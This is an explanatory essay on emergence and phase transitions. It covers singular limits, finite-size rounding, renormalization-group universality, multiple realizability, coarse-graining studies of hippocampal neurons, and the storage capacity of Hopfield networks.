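Menon and Callender answer the claim about real jumps by looking at how a gas condenses. A gas compressed past the point where liquid becomes the more stable phase stays a gas for a while. Random motion keeps forming small droplets. A droplet's surface raises the free energy and its interior lowers it. The surface matters more in a small droplet, so most of them evaporate. A droplet that exceeds a critical size keeps growing until the liquid has replaced the gas. Simulations of the Ising model show the same sequence in finitely many spins when the external field reverses, with small patches of flipped spins shrinking and one large patch spreading. Nothing jumps at any stage, and the diagram that shows a sudden change of volume leaves this process out.

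The same reply applies to the falling drop. At the scale of molecules, the neck narrows to a few molecules, which then move apart. Batterman also points to how different the phases are, but two states can be very different without the change between them being discontinuous. Liquid water, for example, can change gradually into vapour. There is no good evidence that any finite sample of matter contains a true discontinuity, so this part of Batterman's case fails.

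### Whether singular limits are a sign of emergence

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that a property which seems to appear only at infinity may be approached gradually as the number of parts grows. In an illustration that Menon and Callender adapt from him, a curve g equals −1 to the left of −1/N, equals +1 to the right of 1/N, and rises in a straight line between them. For N = 10 it rises over a width of 0.2, and for N = 1,000 over a width of 0.002. Each of these curves is continuous, but their limit is a step. A second function, f, is 1 wherever g has a jump and 0 elsewhere. For every finite N, f is 0 everywhere, but at infinity it is 1 at the centre.

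If we tracked only f, a new property would seem to appear suddenly, but if we also tracked g, we would see its rise get steeper as N grows, until at some finite N no instrument could tell it from a step. A magnet's magnetization, as a function of the field, behaves like g, while the property of having a phase transition in the strict sense behaves like f. So the infinite limit is useful because large finite systems approach it, and the finite theory explains why the approximation is good.

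Butterfield and Bouatta conclude from this that novelty and reduction are compatible, because physicists can deduce the strict singularity from statistical mechanics once they take the limit. They also conclude that a weaker form of the novelty, a very steep change, is already present for finite N, and that only this weaker form is physically real. For the kettle, they adopt Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if the free energy of its infinite counterpart has a singularity. The proposal might also require the system to be large enough, which is a vague condition, but the word "boil" is vague too.

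Mainwood's proposal works well for water but is less helpful for systems with no obvious infinite counterpart. For example, a strip of spins ten wide and a million long can be extended in two ways. Making it endlessly longer gives something like a line, which has no transition above absolute zero, while making it endlessly wider as well gives a sheet, which does have one. Nothing about the strip determines which is its proper infinite version. Brains are harder because nobody has a rule for how an infinite cortex would be connected. Some physical systems lack a well-defined limit altogether, such as galaxies, because gravity acts over long distances, and clusters of a few hundred atoms, because much of their material is surface.

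For such systems physicists have definitions that work at finite size. One defines a phase transition by a range in which adding energy to an isolated system lowers its temperature. Another uses how the zeros of the partition function line up in the complex plane and how their density grows with the number of particles. Menon and Callender report that the two definitions nearly always agree, and that the second reproduces the standard classification for infinite systems. They think no definition picks out exactly the changes that thermodynamics calls phase transitions. At most, then, finite statistical mechanics lacks the concept of a phase transition. They compare the concept to "can opener", a category that no theory of molecules would single out, though nobody thinks that can openers are more than molecules.

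A separate objection is that singular limits turn up where nothing is emergent. Wayne (2010), in *Emergence and Singular Limits*, uses the van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit with feedback that obeys

x″ + x = ε(1 − x²)x′

Here x is the size of the swing at a given moment, each prime stands for a rate of change, and ε is the strength of the feedback. When ε is 0, the circuit keeps swinging forever at its starting amplitude. With any positive ε, however small, the feedback adds energy to small swings and removes it from large ones, and the amplitude settles close to 2. The limit is singular because the circuit has infinitely many possible final amplitudes when ε is exactly zero, but only one when ε is even 0.001.

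But the equation fully explains this. Over one cycle of amplitude A, a weakly driven circuit gains energy in proportion to εA²(1 − A²/4), which is positive below A = 2, zero at 2 and negative above it. With ε = 0.01, a small deviation from that amplitude shrinks to about a third of its size in 16 cycles. Wayne concludes that a singular limit does not imply that lower-level explanation fails. The example has only one circuit, so it also shows that a singular limit does not require many parts.

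Butterfield adds a geometrical case, in which the middle third of a line is removed, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Every stage leaves short lines, which are one-dimensional, but the set left after infinitely many stages has a topological dimension of zero. The dimension jumps at the limit, and Butterfield sees no emergence in that. He also gives examples of emergence in which the limit is not singular. These examples seem to me enough to show that emergence and singular limits are distinct.

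### Approximation and idealization

Norton thinks that many writers have misread what physicists do when they let N go to infinity. In *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) he distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of the actual system (such as "the magnetization is about 0.53"), from an idealization, which is a different system that resembles the actual one in some respects (such as an infinite magnet). A physicist who calculates the properties of larger and larger magnets and finds the values they approach needs only the approximation, not an infinite magnet.

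The difference matters because the limit of the properties may not be a property of the limiting system. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But the limiting shape is an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2, so studying the cylinder would give the wrong ratio for very long ellipsoids. Norton's *Infinite Idealizations* (2012) makes a similar point about the perfectly reversible processes of thermodynamics, which he takes to be approximations of processes that last a very long but finite time.

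Norton also thinks that the two sides in the emergence debate have been comparing different things. Philosophers usually ask whether thermodynamics reduces to the statistical mechanics of all the particles, which it does with the renormalization group. Condensed matter physicists usually ask whether the behaviour of many particles follows from the behaviour of a few. For phase transitions it doesn't, but in other cases it does. The pressure of an ideal gas, for example, is the average pressure of one molecule multiplied by the number of molecules. Norton remarks that few people have considered this second comparison when discussing how mind emerges from brain. A complete account of one isolated neuron might well not explain experience, but it wouldn't explain epileptic seizures either. Emergence from the few to the many is weak emergence as long as the behaviour of the many can be derived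 from all the parts and their interactions.

### Whether explanation requires infinite systems

Batterman's argument from shared behaviour is harder to answer. A finite system's steep curve can approximate a step, but its description can't approximate a fixed point in the same way, because a description either is a fixed point or isn't. Menon and Callender concede that the argument looks strong at first sight. They reply by treating 1/N, where N is the number of spins, as another quantity that changes under coarse-graining, since each round reduces N. Infinite systems have 1/N = 0, and the fixed points lie among them. A large finite system starts very close to 1/N = 0 and stays close for many rounds before it drifts away. As long as its correlations extend over distances much shorter than its own size, no measurement can distinguish it from an infinite system.

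On this account, physicists must study infinite systems to find the fixed points, but they need not assume that a magnet is infinite. Palacios, in a doctoral thesis on phase transitions and reduction, reaches a similar conclusion for continuous transitions, which involve a second infinite limit in the number of coarse-graining rounds. Batterman can still say that the best explanation requires the mathematics of singularities, and Menon and Callender agree that singularities carry information. But being indispensable to an explanation does not make something a feature of the thing explained. Astronomers need the number π, which has infinitely many digits, but this does not imply that a planet has an infinite number of anything. Batterman's remaining claim is about how physicists understand phase transitions, and it does not support the idea that a whole can have properties its parts do not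 determine.

### Symmetry breaking in finite quantum magnets

Quantum theory seems to make the problem worse. The lowest-energy state of a finite quantum magnet with no outside field is an equal mixture of "up" and "down", just as the ammonia molecule's is an equal mixture of its two pyramid shapes. Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, starts from the conflict that in theory only an infinite system can break the symmetry, yet many finite materials do. This threatens what he calls Earman's Principle, after the philosopher John Earman, which says that an effect isn't physically genuine if it disappears when the idealization is removed.

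Landsman's solution is that large finite systems become extremely sensitive to small asymmetries. The mixture of "up" and "down" has a slightly lower energy than the next state, and this gap shrinks exponentially as the magnet grows. The effect of any stray influence that favours one direction depends on its size relative to the gap. Suppose the gap is J × 10^(−N/10) and a stray field makes "up" lower in energy than "down" by 10⁻¹⁵ J. The table gives the probability of finding the magnet pointing up in its lowest-energy state.

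| Number of spins | Gap, in units of J | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 50.0005% |
| 140 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 55% |
| 150 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 85% |
| 160 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 99.8% |

A disturbance far too weak to affect a magnet of 100 spins sets the direction of a magnet of 160. Symmetry breaking appears gradually as finite magnets get larger, and the infinite magnet is the limit of that sequence. This explanation requires some disturbance, because a perfectly symmetrical and isolated magnet would stay in the mixture of directions. Real magnets always have one, since none is isolated to one part in 10¹⁵.

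### How sharp a finite transition is

Physicists can estimate the range of temperatures over which a finite system smooths out a continuous transition, an effect called finite-size rounding. If t is the distance from the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature, the correlation length, which is the typical distance over which spins influence one another, grows as t^(−ν) as t gets smaller. The exponent ν depends on the type of system and is about 0.63 for the three-dimensional Ising model. In that model, the correlation length is roughly 18 spins at 1% from the critical temperature (t = 0.01) and roughly 78 at 0.1%.

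A system with N parts in d dimensions is N^(1/d) parts across. Once the correlation length reaches that size it cannot grow any further, and the transition stops getting sharper. Setting t^(−ν) equal to N^(1/d) gives the width of the blurred region:

t ≈ N^(−1/(dν))

In the three-dimensional Ising model the exponent is about −0.53.

| Number of parts | Parts along one edge | Width of the transition | Width if the critical temperature is 1,000 K |
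|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10 | 3% | 26 K |
| 10⁶ | 100 | 0.07% | 0.7 K |
| 10¹¹ | 4,600 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 thousandths of a degree |
| 10²³ | 46 million | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.7 billionths of a degree |

All these widths are uncertain by a constant factor that depends on the system's shape and on which quantity is measured. In a finite magnet, the response to a weak field has a peak that grows as about N^0.65, whereas in an infinite magnet the response would be infinite at the critical point. The peak occurs slightly away from the infinite magnet's critical temperature, and this offset shrinks with N in the same way as the width.

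The pattern of connections changes these numbers surprisingly little. The transition's width is N^(−1/2) both for a flat sheet of Ising spins and for spins that all interact equally with one another, which gives about 3% for a thousand parts and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for 10¹¹.

A human brain has a little under 10¹¹ neurons. If all of them took part in a single transition of this sort, it would be sharp to a few parts in a million, and no experimenter can control a brain's temperature or chemistry that finely. A transition in a finite brain could therefore still look abrupt. But the width depends on how many parts change together, so a transition in a patch of a thousand neurons, or in a small artificial network, would have a visible width of several per cent. Differences among the neurons could widen it much further. Since the width is never zero, a phase transition in a finite brain cannot justify a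 theory on which experience is strictly all-or-nothing.

### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Another argument for a stronger kind of emergence comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Such problems are called undecidable, and physicists have since shown that some questions about large systems are undecidable too.

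Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2009) called their paper *More Really Is Different*, after Anderson. They studied infinite Ising lattices with a small repeating pattern of couplings and fields. They chose the pattern so that, in the lowest-energy arrangement, each row of spins follows from the row before it by the rule of a cellular automaton. The arrangement is then a record of the automaton's entire history. Some automata can carry out any computation, so the magnetization of the lattice can depend on what a program does over unlimited time. No general method can calculate such properties from the couplings, because it would also solve problems that have no general solution.

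Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a comparable result for quantum particles on a square lattice, each interacting only with its neighbours. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between the lowest state and the next one up, and it usually closes at a quantum critical point. They built a family of interactions for which whether there is a gap depends on whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can therefore always determine correctly from the interactions whether the infinite lattice has a gap. The result also implies that, for any consistent and reasonably strong set of mathematical axioms, there is a particular lattice for which the axioms can neither prove nor disprove that there is a gap.

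Both proofs need an infinite lattice, because a program that runs forever needs unlimited room. A computer can in principle always find the answer for a finite lattice by listing the arrangements of the spins or calculating the energies of the quantum states. Listing them is impractical even for three hundred spins, which have about 10⁹⁰ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a calculation too long to perform is still a derivation, and weak emergence allows derivations of any difficulty.

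Undecidability also applies to a whole class of systems, so a particular system in the class may still be solvable. Onsager solved the ordinary square Ising lattice exactly, although it belongs to a class that has no general solution. The lattices in the proofs are elaborate constructions, and nobody has found a natural material, brain or artificial network that works like them.

One consequence does apply to finite systems. A lattice that encodes a long-running program can look the same at every size until it is large enough to contain the program's last step, and then change abruptly. No algorithm can give an upper limit on that size for every lattice in the family, since anyone with the limit could check every size up to it and determine whether the program stops. So no method can guarantee, for all systems, that the behaviour of small versions will continue in larger ones. Researchers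 who use small networks to predict large ones have to justify the extrapolation in each case.

An infinite lattice comes closer to strong emergence than anything else in this part of physics, because a fixed set of axioms may not be enough to prove how the whole behaves from a description of its parts. But the interactions still determine whether the lattice has a spectral gap, so two infinite lattices with the same interactions cannot differ in that respect. Chalmers's argument about colour does not depend on limits of calculation, since he grants the colour-blind scientist every physical fact about the brain, including those nobody could work out.

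## Universality and the idea that one mind could run on many materials

Batterman's strongest argument for the infinite limit started from universality, the fact that very different materials behave alike near their critical points. Many philosophers similarly believe that the same mental state could occur in a human brain, an alien or a machine. If physicists can explain why a fluid and a magnet behave alike, the same kind of explanation might show why the material of a mind does not matter.

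### How closely fluids and magnets agree

Just below its critical temperature, a magnet's magnetization depends on t, the distance from that temperature as a fraction of it:

m ∝ t^β

The number β is a critical exponent. In mean-field theory it is 1/2, so when t shrinks by a factor of 100, the magnetization shrinks by a factor of 10. In the two-dimensional Ising model β is exactly 1/8, and the same change in t shrinks the magnetization by a factor of 1.8. Nobody has solved the three-dimensional model exactly, but numerical calculations give a β of about 0.326, which corresponds to a factor of 4.5.

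Fluids also have a β. The density difference between liquid water and its vapour corresponds to the magnetization, and it shrinks to zero as the water approaches the end of its boiling line.

| System | β |
|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 |
| Two-dimensional Ising model | 0.125 |
| Iron film one atom thick | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Three-dimensional Ising model | about 0.326 |
| Liquid and vapour, first experiment | 0.324 ± 0.002 |
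| Liquid and vapour, second experiment | 0.341 ± 0.002 |

*The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) describes the iron film experiment by Back and colleagues. They grew the film on a tungsten crystal and checked that its magnetization could point only two ways, as in the Ising model. They also measured how strongly the film responds to a weak field near the critical point. In theory the response grows as t^(−7/4), and they found an exponent of 1.74 ± 0.05. When they rescaled their field, temperature and magnetization data as the theory requires, the points fell on a single predicted curve over 18 orders of magnitude in one variable and almost 32 in the other.

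The two fluid results come from a list of experiments on fluids, liquid mixtures and magnets in *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*. The paper reports substantial agreement with theory, but the two values of β in the table differ by much more than their stated errors. Such measurements are hard partly because the power law is exact only in the limit where t reaches zero. At any nonzero t it needs correction terms, and *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* points out that fluids have some corrections that magnets lack, because a magnet's "up" and "down" states mirror each other exactly and liquid and vapour do not.

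Among magnets, only those whose atoms tend to point along a single axis have the same exponents as fluids. If the atoms can point in any direction in space, β is about 0.37. Systems with the same exponents form a universality class. Mainwood's doctoral thesis on emergence in physics, *Is More Different?* (2006), puts long-chain polymers and percolating systems (such as water seeping through porous rock) in the same class as fluids. This is a mistake, since each has its own exponents.

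### Renormalization, one step at a time

The renormalization group explains these numbers by repeatedly coarse-graining the system. The procedure is easiest to follow for Ising spins on a square lattice with no external magnetic field. At the start, the only parameter is K = J/kT, the coupling strength relative to the thermal energy. K decreases as the temperature rises.

The first step is to reduce the number of spins. One can replace each block of nine by a single spin that follows the majority, but it is simpler to remove every other spin in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin has four neighbours, all of which stay. It can point up or down, and adding the Boltzmann factors for the two cases gives

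e^(KS) + e^(−KS) = 2 cosh(KS)

where S is the sum of the four neighbours. The removed spin has disappeared from the formula, which is largest when the four neighbours agree. They now behave as if they were coupled directly to one another.

The second step is to rewrite the result as an energy for the remaining spins. This can be done exactly, and the new energy contains a coupling of ¼ ln cosh 4K between nearest neighbours, one of half that strength between diagonal neighbours, and a term that links four spins at once. Every further round would add more kinds of term. In 1978 Maris and Kadanoff kept the calculation manageable by dropping the four-spin term and adding the diagonal coupling to the nearest-neighbour one, which gives

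K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K

The third step is to rescale. The remaining spins form a square lattice with a spacing √2 times larger, so shrinking all lengths by a factor of √2 restores the original lattice, now with coupling K′. The fourth step is to repeat the first three.

| Starting K | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0 |
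| 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 0.56 | 0.584 | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.751 | infinity |

Each round of coarse-graining makes a magnet that starts slightly above the critical temperature look hotter, until its spins are independent, and one that starts slightly below it look colder, until its spins are all aligned. Coarse-graining changes nothing at the critical point, which is a fixed point at K = 0.507. This corresponds to kT = 1.97J, compared with Onsager's exact value of 2.27J.

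The exponents come from how fast nearby magnets move away from the fixed point. Each round multiplies a magnet's small distance from the fixed point by 1.45 and divides its correlation length, counted in lattice spacings, by √2. The correlation-length exponent ν is therefore ln √2 / ln 1.45, or about 0.93, and the exact value is 1. Mainwood quotes the physicist Kenneth Wilson, who called Leo Kadanoff's original version of this scheme "absurd, though leading to generalizations that are not absurd." The absurd part is that it drops terms without establishing whether they matter.

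### Why chemistry drops out

Wilson's approach shows which terms matter. It replaces the individual spins with a smooth field φ, the local magnetization averaged over a small region. The energy contains a term for how sharply φ varies from place to place, and a series of terms in φ², φ⁴, φ⁶ and so on. When lengths shrink by a factor b in d dimensions, the coefficient of φⁿ changes, to a first approximation, by a factor of

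b^(d − n(d − 2)/2)

Mainwood tabulates the exponent of b:

| Term | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | Four dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ² | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| φ⁴ | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| φ⁶ | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| φ⁸ | 2 | −1 | −4 | −7 |

Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows under coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks. In three dimensions, the φ⁸ coupling halves with each round of coarse-graining that shrinks lengths by half, so after ten rounds it is about a thousandth of its starting size. Chemistry affects only the couplings' starting sizes. Two materials that differ only in irrelevant couplings look more alike with each round and end up at the same fixed point.

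The number of spatial dimensions still affects the critical exponents because it appears in the formula for how each term changes with scale. Above four dimensions, the φ⁴ term shrinks at larger scales, and mean-field exponents are correct. Below four, it grows and carries the system to a different fixed point with different exponents. This approximate formula is too rough to use in two dimensions, where it makes every term grow. At the true fixed points in two and three dimensions, only the distance from the critical temperature and the external field grow.

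Those two growth rates also determine β. If shrinking lengths by a factor of b multiplies the distance from the critical temperature by b^p and the field by b^q, then β = (d − q)/p in d dimensions. In two dimensions, p is 1 and q is 15/8, so β is 1/8. In three dimensions, p is about 1.587 and q is about 2.482, so β is about 0.326. In four dimensions, p is 2 and q is 3, so β is 1/2, the mean-field value.

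Symmetry survives because it determines which terms can appear in the energy. If reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, there can be no φ³ term, and a field that points along one axis has a different energy from one that can point anywhere. The range of the forces matters too. A chain of spins coupled only to their neighbours never orders above absolute zero, but it does if the coupling falls off slowly enough with distance. Neurons connect over long distances, so a transition in the brain would not necessarily have three-dimensional exponents, even though the brain is three-dimensional.

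The universality class a system appears to belong to also depends on how close it is to its critical point. Butterfield and Bouatta discuss cross-over, in which a weak but relevant coupling eventually drives a system from one fixed point towards another. Long-range magnetic forces between atoms can do this in a ferromagnet, so that over a limited range of temperatures it has the critical exponents of a class it does not ultimately belong to.

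### Multiple realizability

Multiple realizability is the thesis that one mental state can occur in different materials. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, the example is pain, which might go with one physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot. If so, pain is not identical with any one type of physical state. The thesis supports functionalism, the view that what makes a state pain is what it does, such as responding to injury and causing avoidance. Endicott, in *Multiple Realizability*, notes that the same idea is commonplace in computer science, where Alan Turing thought the physical make-up of a machine unimportant to the theory of computation. (Machines keep that independence because engineers design them to, which is a different mechanism from a flow to a fixed point.)

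The thesis does not explain why such different materials would produce the same result. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "a metaphysical mystery" in 1997 and said that he did not even know how to think about it. Batterman offered an answer in 2000. According to Mainwood, he claimed that multiple realizability is a case of universality and that the strategy of the renormalization group, though probably not the same mathematics, can explain it elsewhere.

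Listing how pain arises in humans and then how it arises in Martians would explain each case but not why the same state arises in both. Batterman wanted an explanation that starts from the lower-level theory and shows that most microscopic differences don't matter. For fluids and magnets, the shrinking of irrelevant couplings provides that explanation.

Mainwood challenges the basis of the proposal by arguing that no version of the renormalization group meets both of Batterman's conditions. Batterman requires that the explanation rest wholly on the lower-level theory and that it not work by identifying a sufficient feature that all the cases share. Kadanoff's version starts from a microscopic model, such as the Ising model, but explains only that model's exponents. Wilson's version covers a whole class, but starts from a field whose energy physicists choose based on the symmetry of the large-scale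 behaviour. Mainwood thinks Batterman conflates the two versions.

Mainwood has a point about how textbooks present the method, but he overstates the gap between its two versions. Physicists can rewrite the Ising model's sum over spins exactly as a sum over a smooth field, with coefficients calculated from J and the temperature, so in that case the two versions are connected. Mainwood also finds Wilson's explanation of universality fully satisfactory. His objection therefore shows that the strategy is less novel than Batterman claimed, but it doesn't settle whether the strategy could work for minds.

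He also observes that mean-field theory already predicted universality, but too much of it, because it gives every system the same exponents regardless of dimension. The renormalization group corrected the values and showed which systems share them. A theory of minds based on this model would likewise have to identify which materials could not have minds.

A second group of critics doubts that minds present this mystery at all. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue that minds seem multiply realizable only because people describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Lawrence Shapiro accepts that some cases are real, but only those where the materials differ in ways that causally matter to the shared property. Staining neurons purple would not create a new way of realizing pain, and he thinks replacing them with silicon that has the same electrical activity might not either.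 Similarly, hot water and hot iron can have the same temperature because their particles have the same average kinetic energy, and explaining this does not require the renormalization group.

Critical exponents pass these tests. Fluids and magnets share little besides dimension and symmetry, so Mainwood accepts the exponents as a serious case of multiple realizability. But nobody knows whether pain in a human and pain in a robot would be more like the exponents or more like temperature. If the two share a pattern of electrical activity, that pattern explains what they have in common, and Batterman's strategy isn't needed. Mainwood also reports, with some sympathy, Cliff Hooker's objection that universality covers only part of what philosophers mean by multiple realizability, and so could explain only part of it.

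### What the shared behaviour includes

Systems in the same universality class share exponents, certain ratios and the shape of certain curves near the critical point. Their critical temperatures differ because they depend on all the starting coefficients, including the irrelevant ones. Water, for example, reaches its critical point at 374 °C and carbon dioxide at 31 °C. Away from the critical point, fluids and magnets have very little in common, and even at the critical point, a fluid with the same exponents as a magnet is not magnetic.

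This last limit matters most for the comparison with minds. The order parameters of a fluid and a magnet in the same class grow according to the same law, but the fluid's is a difference in density and the magnet's is a magnetization. Finding the same exponents in a brain and a computer would show that some quantity in each changes according to the same law, but not that it is the same quantity in both, let alone that the computer feels what the brain feels.

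Physics has a broader kind of independence from microscopic detail, which does not require a critical point. Crowther's *Decoupling emergence and reduction in physics* gives the example of superconductors. The standard theory leaves out most of the interactions among the electrons, yet it is often right to within several per cent. Its predictions for the Josephson effect, a current that flows between two superconductors through a thin barrier, are accurate to a few parts per million. These predictions follow from the symmetry breaking alone, as Morrison argued for a superconductor's exact properties. Crowther concludes that Batterman's account of emergence is too narrow, and that physicists should look for large-scale behaviour that is new and largely independent of microscopic detail.

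Her version suits minds better, since few people would say that a mental state exists only at a critical point. But it also depends on a calculation that shows which interactions stop mattering at large scales, and no one has produced one for mental states. That would require a description of mental states in terms of collective variables, a set of microscopic models that includes both neurons and silicon, and a coarse-graining rule that leaves the mental state unchanged. In the Ising model, the rule has to preserve the partition function, which determines the magnetization and other equilibrium properties. Nobody knows what the corresponding quantity would be for pain. Without it, "irrelevant" has no definite meaning, because a detail is irrelevant only to a particular quantity. For example, water's chemistry does not affect the critical exponent β, but it does determine the boiling point.

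### Coarse-graining recordings of neurons

Neuroscientists have tried a more modest version, which coarse-grains recorded activity instead of a theory. In *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) recorded 1,485 cells in a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, while the animal ran along a virtual track. The cells carried a protein that glows when they are active.

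Neurons connect over distances as large as the whole patch under the microscope, so grouping adjacent cells would make little sense. Meshulam and colleagues instead paired the two cells whose activity was most strongly correlated and added their signals together, then did the same with the next most correlated pair until every cell had a partner. They then paired the pairs, and repeated the process until they had clusters of 256 cells, or 512 in some measurements.

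If the neurons were independent, the distribution of activity in the clusters would approach a bell curve as the clusters grew. It approached an exponential shape instead and changed surprisingly little over two orders of magnitude in cluster size, as one would expect near a fixed point. Several other quantities followed power laws:

- The logarithm of the probability that a cluster is silent grew as the cluster size to the power 0.87 ± 0.03. For independent neurons the power would be 1. A cluster of 256 cells was thus silent about as often as 125 independent ones would be.
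- The strengths of the patterns of shared activity within a cluster, ranked from strongest to weakest, fell off with an exponent of 0.71 ± 0.15. This held over little more than a factor of ten in rank.
- Larger clusters changed more slowly, with an exponent of 0.11 ± 0.01. That is a weak effect, since a cluster 128 times larger would keep its activity only about 1.7 times as long.

The exponents agreed within their errors in three mice. The mice's networks cannot have been wired identically, so the result suggests that the exponents are independent of some microscopic details, but all three networks consisted of mouse neurons. A longer companion paper, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), also concluded that a non-trivial fixed point describes the network's collective behaviour.

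Meshulam and colleagues tested whether the scaling came from place cells, which are active only when the animal is in a particular spot. Two cells that prefer the same spot will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The researchers simulated independent place cells with the measured preferences and found no such scaling.

Briguglio, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity*, reached the opposite result with a longer track. They recorded 700 to 870 neurons per session in four mice running through 40-metre virtual environments, and again found power laws. In a space that large, some cells are active in many places and others in few. A model of independent cells that varied in this way, each responding only to the animal's position, reproduced the power laws and matched the measured exponents.

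They traced the effect to the procedure itself. Suppose 1,000 identical cells, each active over one metre, are spread evenly along 40 metres, so that about 25 are active at any spot. Merging neighbouring cells strengthens a cluster's signal until the cluster has about 25 cells. Further merging only lengthens the stretch over which the cluster is active. The curves therefore bend at a cluster size of about 25 and do not follow a power law. When the cells are active over different lengths, the bends occur at different cluster sizes and blur into something close to a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

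Their second test is harder to rebut. A critical exponent should not depend on how much of a large system one samples. When Briguglio and colleagues analysed fewer of their neurons, or a shorter piece of the track, the exponents changed, as the model of independent cells predicted. They conclude that power laws from this procedure are not evidence of critical dynamics in the hippocampus. The recordings do show structured correlations, since pairing cells at random gave the exponents of independent activity, but a shared dependence on position is enough to produce those correlations.

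Nascimento, Castro and Cambrainha (2025) defend the method in *The phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality*. They applied it to models of neurons with known critical points and found scaling only very close to those points. The two results are compatible, because scaling indicates criticality within those models, but a population of independent, varied cells lies outside them, and we cannot tell in advance which kind of system produced a recording. They also found that the width of the time bins used to sort the activity can change the answer substantially, and they propose a way to choose it from the data.

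*Early psychosis shows deviations in scaling behaviour within a critical regime* (2026) applies the same procedure to human recordings from functional MRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, and tests whether the exponents differ between groups. According to the paper, results from such signals depend strongly on how researchers convert them into discrete on-and-off events, so it repeats the comparison with several conversions. Even a reliable difference would link an exponent to a diagnosis without showing that the exponent determines what a patient experiences.

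In the Ising model, physicists can follow the couplings during coarse-graining and see which ones shrink. These studies coarse-grained recordings, which contain only activity, so they could not show whether the chemistry of a synapse is relevant or irrelevant. To show that it is irrelevant, researchers would have to build a model of the interactions, vary the chemistry in it, and find that the differences disappear at larger scales.

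## Phase transitions in artificial neural networks

Researchers can read off the strength of every connection in an artificial neural network, unlike in a mouse's hippocampus. Physicists have calculated the collective behaviour of one kind of network, which the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982 as a model of memory, almost as completely as they have for magnets.

### Recall in Hopfield's network

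A Hopfield network consists of N neurons that each take the value +1 (active) or −1 (silent), like the spins of an Ising magnet. A memory is a pattern that gives every neuron a value. Storing a set of patterns means setting the weight, or connection strength, between each pair of neurons to

w = (1/N) × (sum of ξ × ξ′ over all stored patterns)

where ξ and ξ′ are the values of the two neurons in a pattern. Neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive weight, and neurons that disagree in most get a negative one.

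To recall a memory, the network starts from a damaged copy of it. One neuron at a time adds up the values of all the others, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The energy is

E = −(sum of w × s × s′ over all pairs of neurons)

where s and s′ are the current values of the two neurons. This is the energy of an Ising magnet with no outside field and a different coupling for each pair. No update can raise it, so the network slides into a valley and stops. If the storage has worked, there is a valley at or very near each pattern.

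The order parameter is the overlap m, the average of ξ × s over all neurons. It is 1 for perfect recall, 0.8 if 900 of 1,000 neurons are right, and close to 0 if the network's state is unrelated to the pattern. Apart from a constant, the energy equals −N/2 times the sum of m² over all stored patterns. For a single stored pattern, this is the energy of the mean-field magnet, with the overlap in place of the magnetization.

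When a network stores many patterns, they interfere with one another. If a network of 1,000 neurons stores 100 random patterns and starts from a copy of one with 200 neurons wrong, its overlap with that pattern is 0.6. That pattern pushes each neuron towards its correct value with a strength of 0.6. The other 99 patterns push at random, with a typical strength of √(99/1,000), or about 0.31. One round of updates cuts the errors from 200 to about 30, and further rounds leave only about one.

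With 200 patterns, the typical interference is 0.45. Even if the network starts exactly at a stored pattern, where the correct push has a strength of 1, about 13 neurons flip in the first round. Each wrong neuron weakens the correct push on all the others, so more of them flip.

In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky worked out when this process stops and when it runs away, using methods developed for disordered magnets. They let the number of neurons and the number of patterns go to infinity together, at a fixed ratio α. If the neurons make no random errors, the overlap after recall is erf(y), where erf is a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 and y solves

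√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) e^(−y²)

The right-hand side is never greater than 0.525, so there is no solution for α above about 0.138. At that point the overlap falls from 0.967 to zero, which is a first-order transition. The table shows its effect in a network of 1,000 neurons.

| Stored patterns | Neurons wrong after recall |
|---|---|
| 50 | none |
| 100 | 1 |
| 120 | 3 |
| 130 | 6 |
| 137 | 12 |
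| just below the limit of 138 | 16 |
| above the limit | recall fails |

Hopfield had already seen recall break down at about 0.15 patterns per neuron in small simulations. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the number of patterns at which recall collapses varies, because some random sets of patterns interfere with each other more than others do. Past the limit, the network's state may still faintly resemble the memory it started from.

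Well before recall fails, above about 0.05 patterns per neuron, or 50 patterns in this network, states that resemble no single memory have lower energy than the memories. The memories remain as higher valleys that the network can't easily leave, much as very clean water stays liquid below 0 °C.

So a network of simple neuron-like parts can have a phase transition in the physicist's full sense, and step 2 of the argument about minds is sound at least for this network. Adding patterns to a network of fixed size takes it across its threshold, and it then loses an ability it had. Doubling both the neurons and the patterns does not, because α stays the same.

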